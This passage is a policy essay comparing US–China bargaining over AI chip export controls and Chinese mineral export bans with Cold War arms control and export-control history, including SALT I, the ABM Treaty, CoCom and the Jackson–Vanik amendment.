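# Limiting One's Own Capabilities or Relaxing Denial of a Rival's: What US–China AI Bargains Trade

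## Limiting oneself and denying a rival: the two kinds of concession

States that compete over a strategic technology sometimes bargain over it, and they can offer each other two kinds of concession. The first is a promise to build less than they could. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each capped the number of their own launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. The second is to let a rival buy something they had been withholding. The United States did this in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had reviewed applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, under a "presumption of denial". Under the new rule, they decided case by case, provided the seller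 met a list of conditions.

The main US–Soviet arms agreements capped the two sides' weapons. Bargaining between the United States and China over AI has mostly concerned access to supplies. Washington loosens or tightens the supply of chips, and Beijing does the same with minerals that foreign factories need.

The historical contrast is imperfect, because Western countries also kept technology from their rival during the Cold War. They coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom, which lasted until 1994, as *Export Control And Emerging Technology in the Context of Strategic Competition* (2022) recounts. A historical review, *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), found that during and after the Cold War, governments used several approaches to dangerous dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), from denial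 to rules agreed among all concerned. Their choice depended partly on the technology and on how widely it had already spread. Washington withheld technology from Moscow in the same years that it negotiated missile caps with it, so comparing kinds of bargain makes more sense than comparing eras.

### Self-limitation, denial and relaxation of denial

Self-limitation is a state's commitment to cap, freeze, reduce or forgo something it could build or do. Denial means measures that keep a rival from obtaining inputs it needs, such as export controls, embargoes and sanctions. Relaxing denial means granting, restoring or promising access that a state had withheld. A government usually does this by suspending a rule or by issuing export licences, which permit particular sales of controlled items abroad.

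Self-limitation acts on a state's own stock, such as the launchers it has in the ground, while denial acts on the flow of inputs to a rival and so affects the rival's stock only gradually. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to release AI systems, gives the example of chip controls, which may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a system it has already trained. Similarly, a government that relaxes denial and later changes its mind can cancel a licence to stop further shipments, but the chips already delivered will keep running.

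The two kinds of concession also differ in what the conceding state gives up. A state that caps its launchers gives up forces it could have had. If it instead lets its rival buy chips, it loses some of its lead, but it keeps all its own capabilities and its companies earn money on the sale.

Export controls are also easy to create as bargaining chips. Building weapons to trade away takes years and a large budget, while a new export control can take one letter. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States used such letters in 2025 to restrict sales to China of ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear bearing on national security. It then lifted the restrictions in exchange for Chinese licences for rare earths.

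Relaxation is often partial and temporary. As part of the current truce, China has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the suspension's end date as 27 January 2027. A separate Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users has stayed in force throughout, according to the Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

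### What frontier AI needs, and who can withhold it

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, depends above all on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips, which take very complex machines to make. Each chip needs fast memory beside it, and the data centres that house the chips need a great deal of electricity. Researchers and engineers then have to turn all this into a working model.

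US control is strongest over chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and a projected 2.2% in 2027. It also rates the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. If both findings are right, China is short of chips more than it is short of good ones, and permission to buy H200s matters mainly because Nvidia can make so many of them.

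American control over chipmaking tools depends on allies. The most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, come from the Dutch company ASML. CSIS notes that Washington claimed authority over Dutch equipment because American technology had gone into it, and maintained that claim until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use. The American hold looks weaker there because Chinese producers already make an older generation, HBM2, and had announced plans to ship the next one by 2026.

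A Chinese company can get around a ban on buying chips through remote access, which means renting the use of chips in another country's data centre. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas rental and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the United States acted to restrict such rentals. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power. This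 equals about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule, which covers chips rated below 21,000.

How much this will deny China depends on enforcement, which is hard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls rely on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries and stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

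Washington can withhold finished models too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how a government letter required Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The November rule removed the separate export classification for model weights, but the 2018 law behind the controls remains.

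Power and talent are harder for a rival to withhold. A country generates most of its electricity at home. The American controls limit access to expertise in one area, technical support for Chinese chipmaking, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes, but China has a large research workforce of its own. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports that Chinese filings for generative AI patents over the past decade were six times the American number. Patent counts measure volume better than quality, though, and the same paper gives the United States the lead in high-impact research.

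China's leverage lies in minerals. *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey data sheet (Schnebele, 2026), puts China's share of the world's primary gallium at 99%. The metal goes into components for telecommunications, high-performance computers and weapons, and in many defence uses nothing else works as well. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987. Producers outside China made roughly 9,000 kilograms in 2025, and American industry reported using about 19,000.

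China banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025, but the ban had less effect than those figures would suggest. Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, at a price about 30% higher. The metal presumably came through third countries. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers, a more finished product, fell by an estimated 24%. So the ban raised the price of gallium but did not cut off the American supply. Rental and smuggling have similarly provided ways around American chip controls.

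Rare earths give China broader leverage. Manufacturers need these metals for the strong permanent magnets in motors, among other things. China does around 60% of the mining of magnet rare earths and almost 95% of magnet production, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. When China imposed export controls in April 2025, some carmakers cut output or stopped their production lines. China announced much wider controls that October and then suspended them. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, in cars, electronics, defence and energy.

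The United States withholds things that Chinese AI developers need, and China responds by withholding things that much of the rest of the world's industry needs, little of which is AI. Bargaining over chips therefore tends to involve linkage, in which progress on one issue depends on concessions on another.

### Stability and pace

A deal stabilizes a competition if it lowers each side's incentive to build more, hurry or strike first, and keeps it low as relative power shifts. Pace is how fast one or both sides advance, and it can change a lot while the incentives to race stay the same.

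Suppose that a leading country adds 100 units of compute a year and its rival adds 20. If the leader tightens its export controls, the rival might add only 10. If the leader relaxes them, the rival might add 40, while the leader's chip companies might invest their new revenue in better products and help the leader add 110. Tightening slows the rival, while relaxing speeds up both countries and narrows the ratio of their annual additions from 5 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Neither change gives either country less reason to want more compute or to worry about what the other will do with its own. With a cap on both countries, however, each would know the most it had to prepare for, provided it could check that the other was complying.

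Caps do not automatically create stability, however. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer separates arms control that aims at stability from arms control that aims at advantage. Agreements aimed at stability restrict weapons that reward whoever shoots first. A state seeking advantage uses an agreement to set the pace of the competition, for instance by delaying a contest until conditions suit it better, and expects to drop the agreement once it stops being useful. One treaty can serve both aims, because officials on the same side may support it for opposite reasons. Maurer also reports that some scholars deny that anyone can reliably sort weapons into stabilizing and destabilizing ones. AI chips would pose the same problem, because they can train a weapons system or a translation service.

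Analysts disagree even about how denial affects the pace of China's progress. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* holds that restrictions on chipmaking equipment set China back years, while restrictions on chips only accelerated its efforts to build its own industry. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who worked around them with models that need less compute. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds little evidence, current or historical, that the resulting performance gap will last. That conclusion fits poorly with its own production figures, which show China's share shrinking. Denial has probably slowed China in the short run, but nobody yet knows for how long.

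Relaxing denial does not simply undo these effects. In 2025 the United States blocked sales of chip-design software to China, and Beijing moved funding to domestic suppliers. Washington lifted the restriction within weeks, but China's urgency about replacing American software continued, according to CSIS. This is a single episode, and the analysts who report it oppose using export controls as leverage. Still, the result is to be expected, because a buyer that has been cut off once has good reason to prepare for the next time, even after deliveries resume.

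### Three questions to ask of each deal

Three questions help to show whether a deal does anything beyond changing the pace:

1. Does the deal put a ceiling on anything?
2. Does keeping it still suit both sides once relative power has shifted?
3. What can the injured side do after a breach, and how fast?

The January 2026 rule limits shipments of a given chip to China to 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. The limit therefore rises with American purchases rather than setting a fixed ceiling. If American customers buy a million chips, Chinese customers may buy half a million. The rule also limits how powerful the exported chips may be. Neither provision restricts what China may build for itself or how much compute either country may accumulate.

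Shifts in power matter because each side compares a deal with its no-deal payoff, what it expects to get if bargaining fails. A side can demand more when that payoff is higher. Leverage from denial tends to shrink as the other side finds substitutes. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), the top supplier's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and it would reach 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. American leverage over chips could also shrink if Chinese production grows faster than currently forecast. A government that expects its leverage to weaken has a reason to use it early, while its rival has a reason to wait.

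A state that catches its rival exceeding a cap on missiles can respond by building more, but that takes years, so a cap is safer when each side can detect cheating early. A state can respond much faster to a breach of an access deal. For example, China's suspension of its gallium ban was due to end on 27 November 2026, eight days after the American rule on remote access took effect. The Straits Times observed that Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire, without announcing anything new. Beijing instead extended the suspension for two months, and a scholar at Fudan University told the newspaper that China was keeping a "re-escalation switch".

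Such speed may discourage cheating, but it also makes escalation easy. In autumn 2025, when the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its restricted list, China responded within two weeks with its wider rare-earth controls. A quick response can also be weak, because the United States cannot take back chips already in Chinese data centres, and buyers of Chinese minerals can prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling. The IEA estimates that stockpiles of 11 high-risk materials for all countries other than the dominant supplier would have a net cost of under $900 million a year.

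## SALT I and the ABM Treaty: each side caps its own forces

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were building long-range nuclear missiles and defences against them. From November 1969 they negotiated over both in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, capped the interceptors and radars each side could deploy against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

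### The ceilings of 1972

The ABM Treaty let each side defend two places: its capital and one field of land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, two sites could not protect a whole country, so each side's missiles could still get through in retaliation. The treaty's text, in the copy at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each site and also limited radars. In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one site each.

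The launcher freeze set different levels for the two sides. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history of the talks drawn from American archives, gives these figures:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total launchers | 1,710 | 2,347 |
| Warheads on these missiles | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

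The Soviet Union could increase its submarine launchers to 950, but only by dismantling older launchers to make room for new ones, according to a summary hosted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

The freeze on launchers restricted the Soviet Union more than the United States, because the Americans had stopped adding ICBMs in 1968 while the Soviets were still building them. Marshall Wright, an American official, warned the day before the signing that the public would ask why the United States had accepted the smaller number. He thought the answer, that only the Soviets had an active programme, would satisfy almost nobody.

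The main American sacrifice was in missile defence. In 1969 the Nixon administration proposed Safeguard, a system with 12 sites across the country. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, expected American electronics and computing to make it far better than anything the Soviets could produce.

Neither side had to admit inspectors, because ICBMs sat in fixed silos that satellites could photograph and analysts could count. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that better satellites made SALT I possible, whereas a similar American freeze proposal had failed in 1964.

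### Why a cap on defences could restrain offence

Suppose a country wants to be sure of landing 100 warheads on a rival that attacks it. If the rival has 100 interceptors and each can stop one warhead, the country needs 200 warheads that would survive the attack. If the rival has 1,000 interceptors, the country needs 1,100. A country that does not know how many interceptors its rival will build has a reason to prepare for the larger number. The rival will then see the extra warheads and want more interceptors. A cap on interceptors removes this reason for building warheads.

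Defences could also make a first strike more attractive. A country that attacked first would destroy many of its rival's missiles on the ground, and its interceptors would then have to stop only the rest. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to build a defence that could blunt the other's retaliation.

American planning in the 1960s had followed this logic. In January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, President Lyndon Johnson authorised work on MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allow one missile to carry several warheads to separate targets. The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in 1966. After failing to get talks started, Johnson decided to deploy a limited American system.

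Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at SALT, argued in 1969 that freezing Soviet defences would remove the threat that largely justified MIRVs. The ABM Treaty did freeze those defences, which took away one motive for building more warheads, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs for other reasons. The military valued them as a cheap way to multiply firepower, and Nixon and Kissinger hoped they would restore an American lead.

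### Multiple warheads: the gap in the freeze

SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The United States could therefore have fewer launchers than the Soviet Union but more than one and a half times as many warheads. Kissinger told the senators that this lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs too.

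Kieninger calls this a mistake. The Soviet Union started testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, then added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. Some American intelligence projections put that force at as many as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Those projections assumed a sharp acceleration, because 500 a year would have added only about 5,000 in a decade. Even the slower rate would have more than doubled the 1972 Soviet total of land- and sea-based warheads.

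MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. If two countries each have 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, an attacker has to fire its whole force to aim one warhead at every enemy silo. With three warheads per missile, it needs to fire only 34 and keeps 66 in reserve. In June 1969, American officials calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could deliver 3,200 accurate warheads against American silos. A few hundred Safeguard interceptors would have done little to protect the silos.

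Smith had warned in the summer of 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He wanted a "stop where we are" agreement that covered launchers, defences and MIRVs together. Nixon did not let him propose it to the Soviets.

Timing mattered because radar and satellites could detect flight tests of MIRVs, but once testing was over, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968 and finished testing in the summer of 1970. In April 1970 it proposed a ban on testing and deployment, but not production, that required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment, but not testing, with no inspections. Each side's proposal would have allowed the activity that side most needed. According to Kieninger, the White House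 had added the inspections so that Moscow would refuse.

It is unknown whether the Soviets would have accepted a serious offer. They never raised MIRVs in the first round of talks, and because they were behind in the technology, they might have seen a ban on testing as a way to keep them there. The claim that SALT I diverted the arms race can also be overstated. The American MIRV programme was seven years old when Nixon signed the agreement, and without the freeze the two sides might have built more launchers as well as more warheads. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the freeze stopped the competition in launchers but let it continue in warheads.

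Kissinger came to a similar view. In March 1973 he told the new head of the American delegation that equal numbers of MIRVs on both sides would make it "a first strike world again". That May he proposed that the Soviets stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the Americans kept theirs, and Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him.

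### From SALT II to the end of New START

The next agreements gradually closed the gap. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 2,400 launchers, of which up to 1,320 could have MIRVs. Brezhnev also dropped a demand for compensation for American nuclear forces based in Europe. Disputes over a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles held up the treaty until 1979.

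| Agreement | A key limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles per side | The US Senate never ratified it |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START (1991) | 6,000 warheads per side, under agreed counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads per side | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

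It thus took 19 years to get from a cap on launchers to a treaty that capped warheads. Today no treaty limits either country's nuclear arsenal. When New START ended, the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year if Washington did the same. The Americans declined because they wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*), and in August no talks were under way. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

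On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Multiple warheads have become an issue again. Many American missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, and the military can add more, which it calls uploading. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva said the United States had confirmed it was ready to upload warheads, Mamrov (2026) reported in *Гатилов* for the Russian state outlet Vesti. Balzer (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the administration would be right to go ahead.

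### Disarmament, stability and advantage

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer adds disarmament to the aims of stability and advantage, and traces each of the three to a different belief about what causes war.

People who blame war on arms industries and the militarism around them want disarmament, and they value even a small treaty as a step towards dismantling weapons and the institutions that promote them. People who blame war on weapons that reward a first strike want stability. People who believe some states are more aggressive than others want advantage, meaning limits that leave the peaceful side stronger, and they tend to count their own country as the peaceful one. The historical record does not settle which of these beliefs is right.

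All three camps supported the ABM Treaty, though not at the same time. Smith and the State Department wanted stability and would have preferred to ban missile defences altogether. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted advantage and at first insisted on all 12 Safeguard sites. After the Senate came within one vote of blocking even the first phase, which covered two sites, Laird and Packard favoured a strict limit because it would hold the Soviets to the number of sites Congress was willing to fund for the United States.

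They changed their minds again when Congress seemed likely to pay for more. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, and the American delegation spent most of a year on this demand before falling back to two for one. Later the Pentagon proposed a system of thousands of small interceptors for the United States, while still limiting the Soviets to one site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

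Those who sought advantage still got terms they cared about. The treaty let both sides keep a working site, test at agreed ranges and research new kinds of defence. It also let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it, a clause the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary. Smith's camp saw the treaty as a permanent ban on a dangerous technology, while Laird's camp hoped it would hold the Soviets back until American technology and politics were ready for a larger system. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament also backed the treaty, because they thought neither side would cut its missiles deeply while the other could build defences.

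This history shows that motives are a poor guide to how an agreement will work. Officials who expected to discard the treaty one day accepted the same limit of 200 interceptors as those who wanted it to last forever, and the Soviets had the same assurance either way while it was in force.

### Weapons programmes as bargaining chips

In the arms talks of this period, a bargaining chip was a weapons programme that a government funded partly to trade it away. Safeguard was the main example. The Soviet leaders wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences, and in 1970 they twice offered to sign a separate ABM treaty. Kissinger turned down the first offer because he thought an early agreement on defences would leave Washington no way to persuade Moscow to restrain its missiles. After the second, Smith suggested winning domestic support for an American ABM deployment and then using it to get the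 Soviets to halt their build-up of submarine missiles.

The final bargain took roughly that form. Until late April 1971, the Soviet side insisted on settling defences before discussing offensive weapons. It then gave way, and in May Nixon announced that the two sides would negotiate limits on both. Nixon had also tried linkage, making the start of talks depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, but this achieved little, partly because Moscow had limited influence over North Vietnam. The prospect of an American missile defence gave him more leverage because it bore directly on what the Soviets feared.

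A bargaining chip of this kind is expensive, and the government that creates it may become unwilling to give it up. Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a 50–50 tie in the Senate in August 1969 to fund Safeguard, and Laird and Packard wanted to keep as much of it as they could. Such a chip also loses value once the rival has the same thing. The United States might have won large concessions by trading MIRVs in 1969, when it alone was testing them. By 1974 the Soviets were deploying their own, and Kissinger was privately considering giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine to get limits on them.

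### Why such agreements are rare

Two rivals that both build more weapons may end up no safer than before. Both could save money by agreeing to build less, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman point out that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors look wherever they like. They argue that inspections often reveal too much, since a visit to check for banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

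Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the arming state admits no inspectors, a deal is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined savings from a deal. G is how much better off the arming state is if it succeeds than if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left-hand side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating.

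This example uses invented values of S = 20, G = 50 and k = 1, and ignores discounting. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state needs to detect only about 11% of the efforts still under way. If the chance is 30%, it needs to detect about 57%. The faster a state can build a weapon, the better the monitoring has to be. Monitoring is also harder when the weapon resembles civilian goods, so Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power.

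If satellites and spies cannot provide enough information, the arming state has to allow inspections. These must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would do better to use what it learned to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, there is no deal. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the arming state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

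Coe and Vaynman test this on arms races that make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have shown it how to reach him.
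- **The great powers between the world wars.** Governments agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly turn to military use. France insisted on inspections for these. Britain refused them, partly because they would have shown how small its own stocks of war material were.
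- **The American freeze proposal of 1964 and SALT I.** Satellite photography improved between the two, and only SALT I succeeded.
- **The INF Treaty.** Its missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites were not enough. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, and later realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, it proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that would recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others. The two sides then agreed.

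The cases fit the theory, but two of them also have other explanations. In 1964 the Soviets were far behind in missiles, and Kieninger argues that they refused a freeze because it would have preserved the American lead. By 1972 they had caught up and satellite surveillance had improved, so comparing the two years cannot show which change mattered more. In the INF talks, the Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections and were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Leaders who already wanted a treaty would have been more willing to believe this.

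The wish to keep an advantage seems to have been the real obstacle to banning MIRVs, though the stated one was monitoring. The State Department, Kissinger's scientific advisers and an outside committee all believed the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and the White House demanded inspections because it did not want the ban.

### The three questions in this case

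The 1972 agreements capped defensive sites, interceptors and launchers, and the caps did not rise when one side built more of something else. The agreements reduced the reasons to build more interceptors and launchers, but did much less to reduce the overall incentive to compete, because each side could still add warheads.

The balance behind SALT I began to change within two years, once the Soviets could put MIRVs on their own missiles, while the ABM Treaty outlasted the Soviet Union. By the late 1990s, many Americans thought missile defence was ready for serious testing, and the small arsenals of hostile states like North Korea gave them a new reason to want it. President Bill Clinton's administration tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended for the United States six months later. Within days,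 workers broke ground on a test site in Alaska that the treaty would have banned, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

After a breach, the injured side could withdraw and build up its own forces. That response was slow, but this mattered less here because the cheater also needed years to build, and satellites would probably have caught a large violation early. A limit on warheads gives less warning, since a country can load spare warheads onto its existing missiles much faster than it can build new missiles.

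## CoCom: Western technology denial and its relaxation during détente

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, coordinated Western restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. During détente, a period of reduced tension during most of the 1970s, American leaders tried to gain Soviet cooperation in exchange for some of the access they were withholding.

### Lists, exceptions and the embargo on China

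CoCom's members were the United States, Japan and most NATO countries. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17. CoCom was never based on a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet bloc trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), which compares CoCom with current controls on China. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of items, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery, that members would not sell to communist countries.

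A member that wanted to sell a listed item could request an exception. It had to show that the item had lost its military importance or would probably stay in civilian use. CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale. In 1978, for example, the United States asked to sell a welding laser to the Soviet Zil car plant. Another member objected because the United States had recently opposed that member's sale of the same type of equipment to the same plant, and the United States withdrew its request. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, recounts the case in *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983).

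Each government issued its own export licences and could restrict more than the common lists required, and the United States restricted much more. Yungblyud and Ilyin (2023) report in *Debate Around U.S. Foreign Trade Legislation as an Element of Détente* that in 1969 two senators counted about 1,100 non-military goods that were on American control lists but not on CoCom's. Communist countries could buy these goods from American allies.

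China at first faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, explain that the Soviet controls were part of a long-term competition with another superpower, while the embargo on China was a punishment for fighting in the Korean War. A related body, ChinCom, administered the embargo. The allies dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 but introduced a narrower set of 42 items in 1969 to hinder Chinese nuclear testing, as Gong (2025) describes in *Computers for China*.

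### Linkage and the price of a licence

The Nixon administration applied linkage to trade. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that its strategy was "to use trade concessions as a political instrument", granting them in measured doses when the Soviets cooperated and withholding them when they did not.

Congress was meanwhile trying to loosen the controls for commercial reasons. A 1949 law let the president block exports that would strengthen a hostile country's military or economic potential. In 1969 Senators Walter Mondale and Edmund Muskie proposed dropping the economic test and considering whether the buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. Conservatives in the House of Representatives toughened the bill before it became the Export Administration Act. In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Gustafson (1981) calls this act and its successors uneasy compromises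 between protecting security and promoting exports.

The Nixon administration had opposed new legislation. A general loosening of export controls would have given the Soviets some of what Nixon hoped to trade, with nothing in return. In May 1969 he refused several licences for industrial equipment, but told officials to be ready to liberalise trade generously if relations improved.

One of the refused sales was of gear-cutting machines for Soviet vehicle plants. The United States restricted these machines, but CoCom did not. As the case dragged on, officials disagreed about what to seek in return for a licence. The State Department suggested approving the sale and then quietly asking Moscow to help improve conditions for American prisoners in North Vietnam. Packard, at the Defense Department, wanted to approve it and review the decision after three or four months, depending on progress in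 the Vietnam peace talks and on the prisoners. His superior, Laird, wanted a specific Soviet concession first. The Soviets knew Washington wanted something in return and publicly rejected the idea. Nixon turned the application down three times, then approved the export of 311 machines in May 1971. GAO found no record of his reasons.

The Soviets could easily refuse because they had other suppliers. If an American machine costs $100,000 and an equally good West German one costs $110,000, permission to buy the American machine is worth only $10,000 to the buyer, which is a weak reason to put pressure on an ally at war. In bargaining theory terms, the Soviet no-deal payoff was high. Several US government departments had already agreed in 1969 that the restrictions did communist economies very little damage.

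### The 1972 trade agreement and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

The Soviet Union also wanted two things that only the United States could give. One was most-favoured-nation status, meaning the ordinary tariff rates a country charges most of its trading partners. The other was credit from the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances American exports. In March 1971 Nixon was still putting off any new initiative on either, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's documentary history.

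Nixon changed course after the Moscow summit of May 1972. On 18 October the two governments signed a trade agreement in which the United States promised most-favoured-nation status and the Soviet Union agreed to settle its debts from the Second World War. The *Tape Subject Log* of the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff lists the Export-Import Bank among the subjects that Nixon discussed with the Soviet trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev, that day.

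Nixon could approve an export licence himself, but he needed Congress to change the tariffs. The Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 denied most-favoured-nation tariff status to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its supporters were mainly concerned with Soviet Jews who wanted to leave. A separate law limited Export-Import Bank credits to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government regarded emigration as an internal matter, and in January 1975 it refused to bring the trade agreement into force on these terms.

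The failure shows a weakness of offering access in exchange for concessions. Soviet leaders had negotiated terms with the president, and two years later Congress demanded different ones. Kissinger had wanted restraint in foreign policy, whereas Jackson and Vanik wanted a change in how the Soviet government treated its own citizens. A government that expects this to happen again will concede less for the next promise of access.

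### Did trade concessions buy arms limits?

Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, often handled both trade and arms control. *Nixon and Arms Control*, from the University of Virginia Press, records that in January 1971 Kissinger made Dobrynin a conditional offer of a treaty on missile defences. In late May, days after Nixon announced a breakthrough in the SALT talks, Kissinger called Dobrynin in to discuss trade and told him that Nixon had approved the gear-cutting machines, the sale of a British computer and some machine tools.

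Kissinger's account of the meeting, in a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, calls these decisions "unilateral relaxations". He had just learned that the government had decided to allow the computer sale, and he "at least wanted to get some political credit". The memorandum records no request for an arms concession in return. The two men then discussed Berlin, China's seat at the United Nations and Vietnam.

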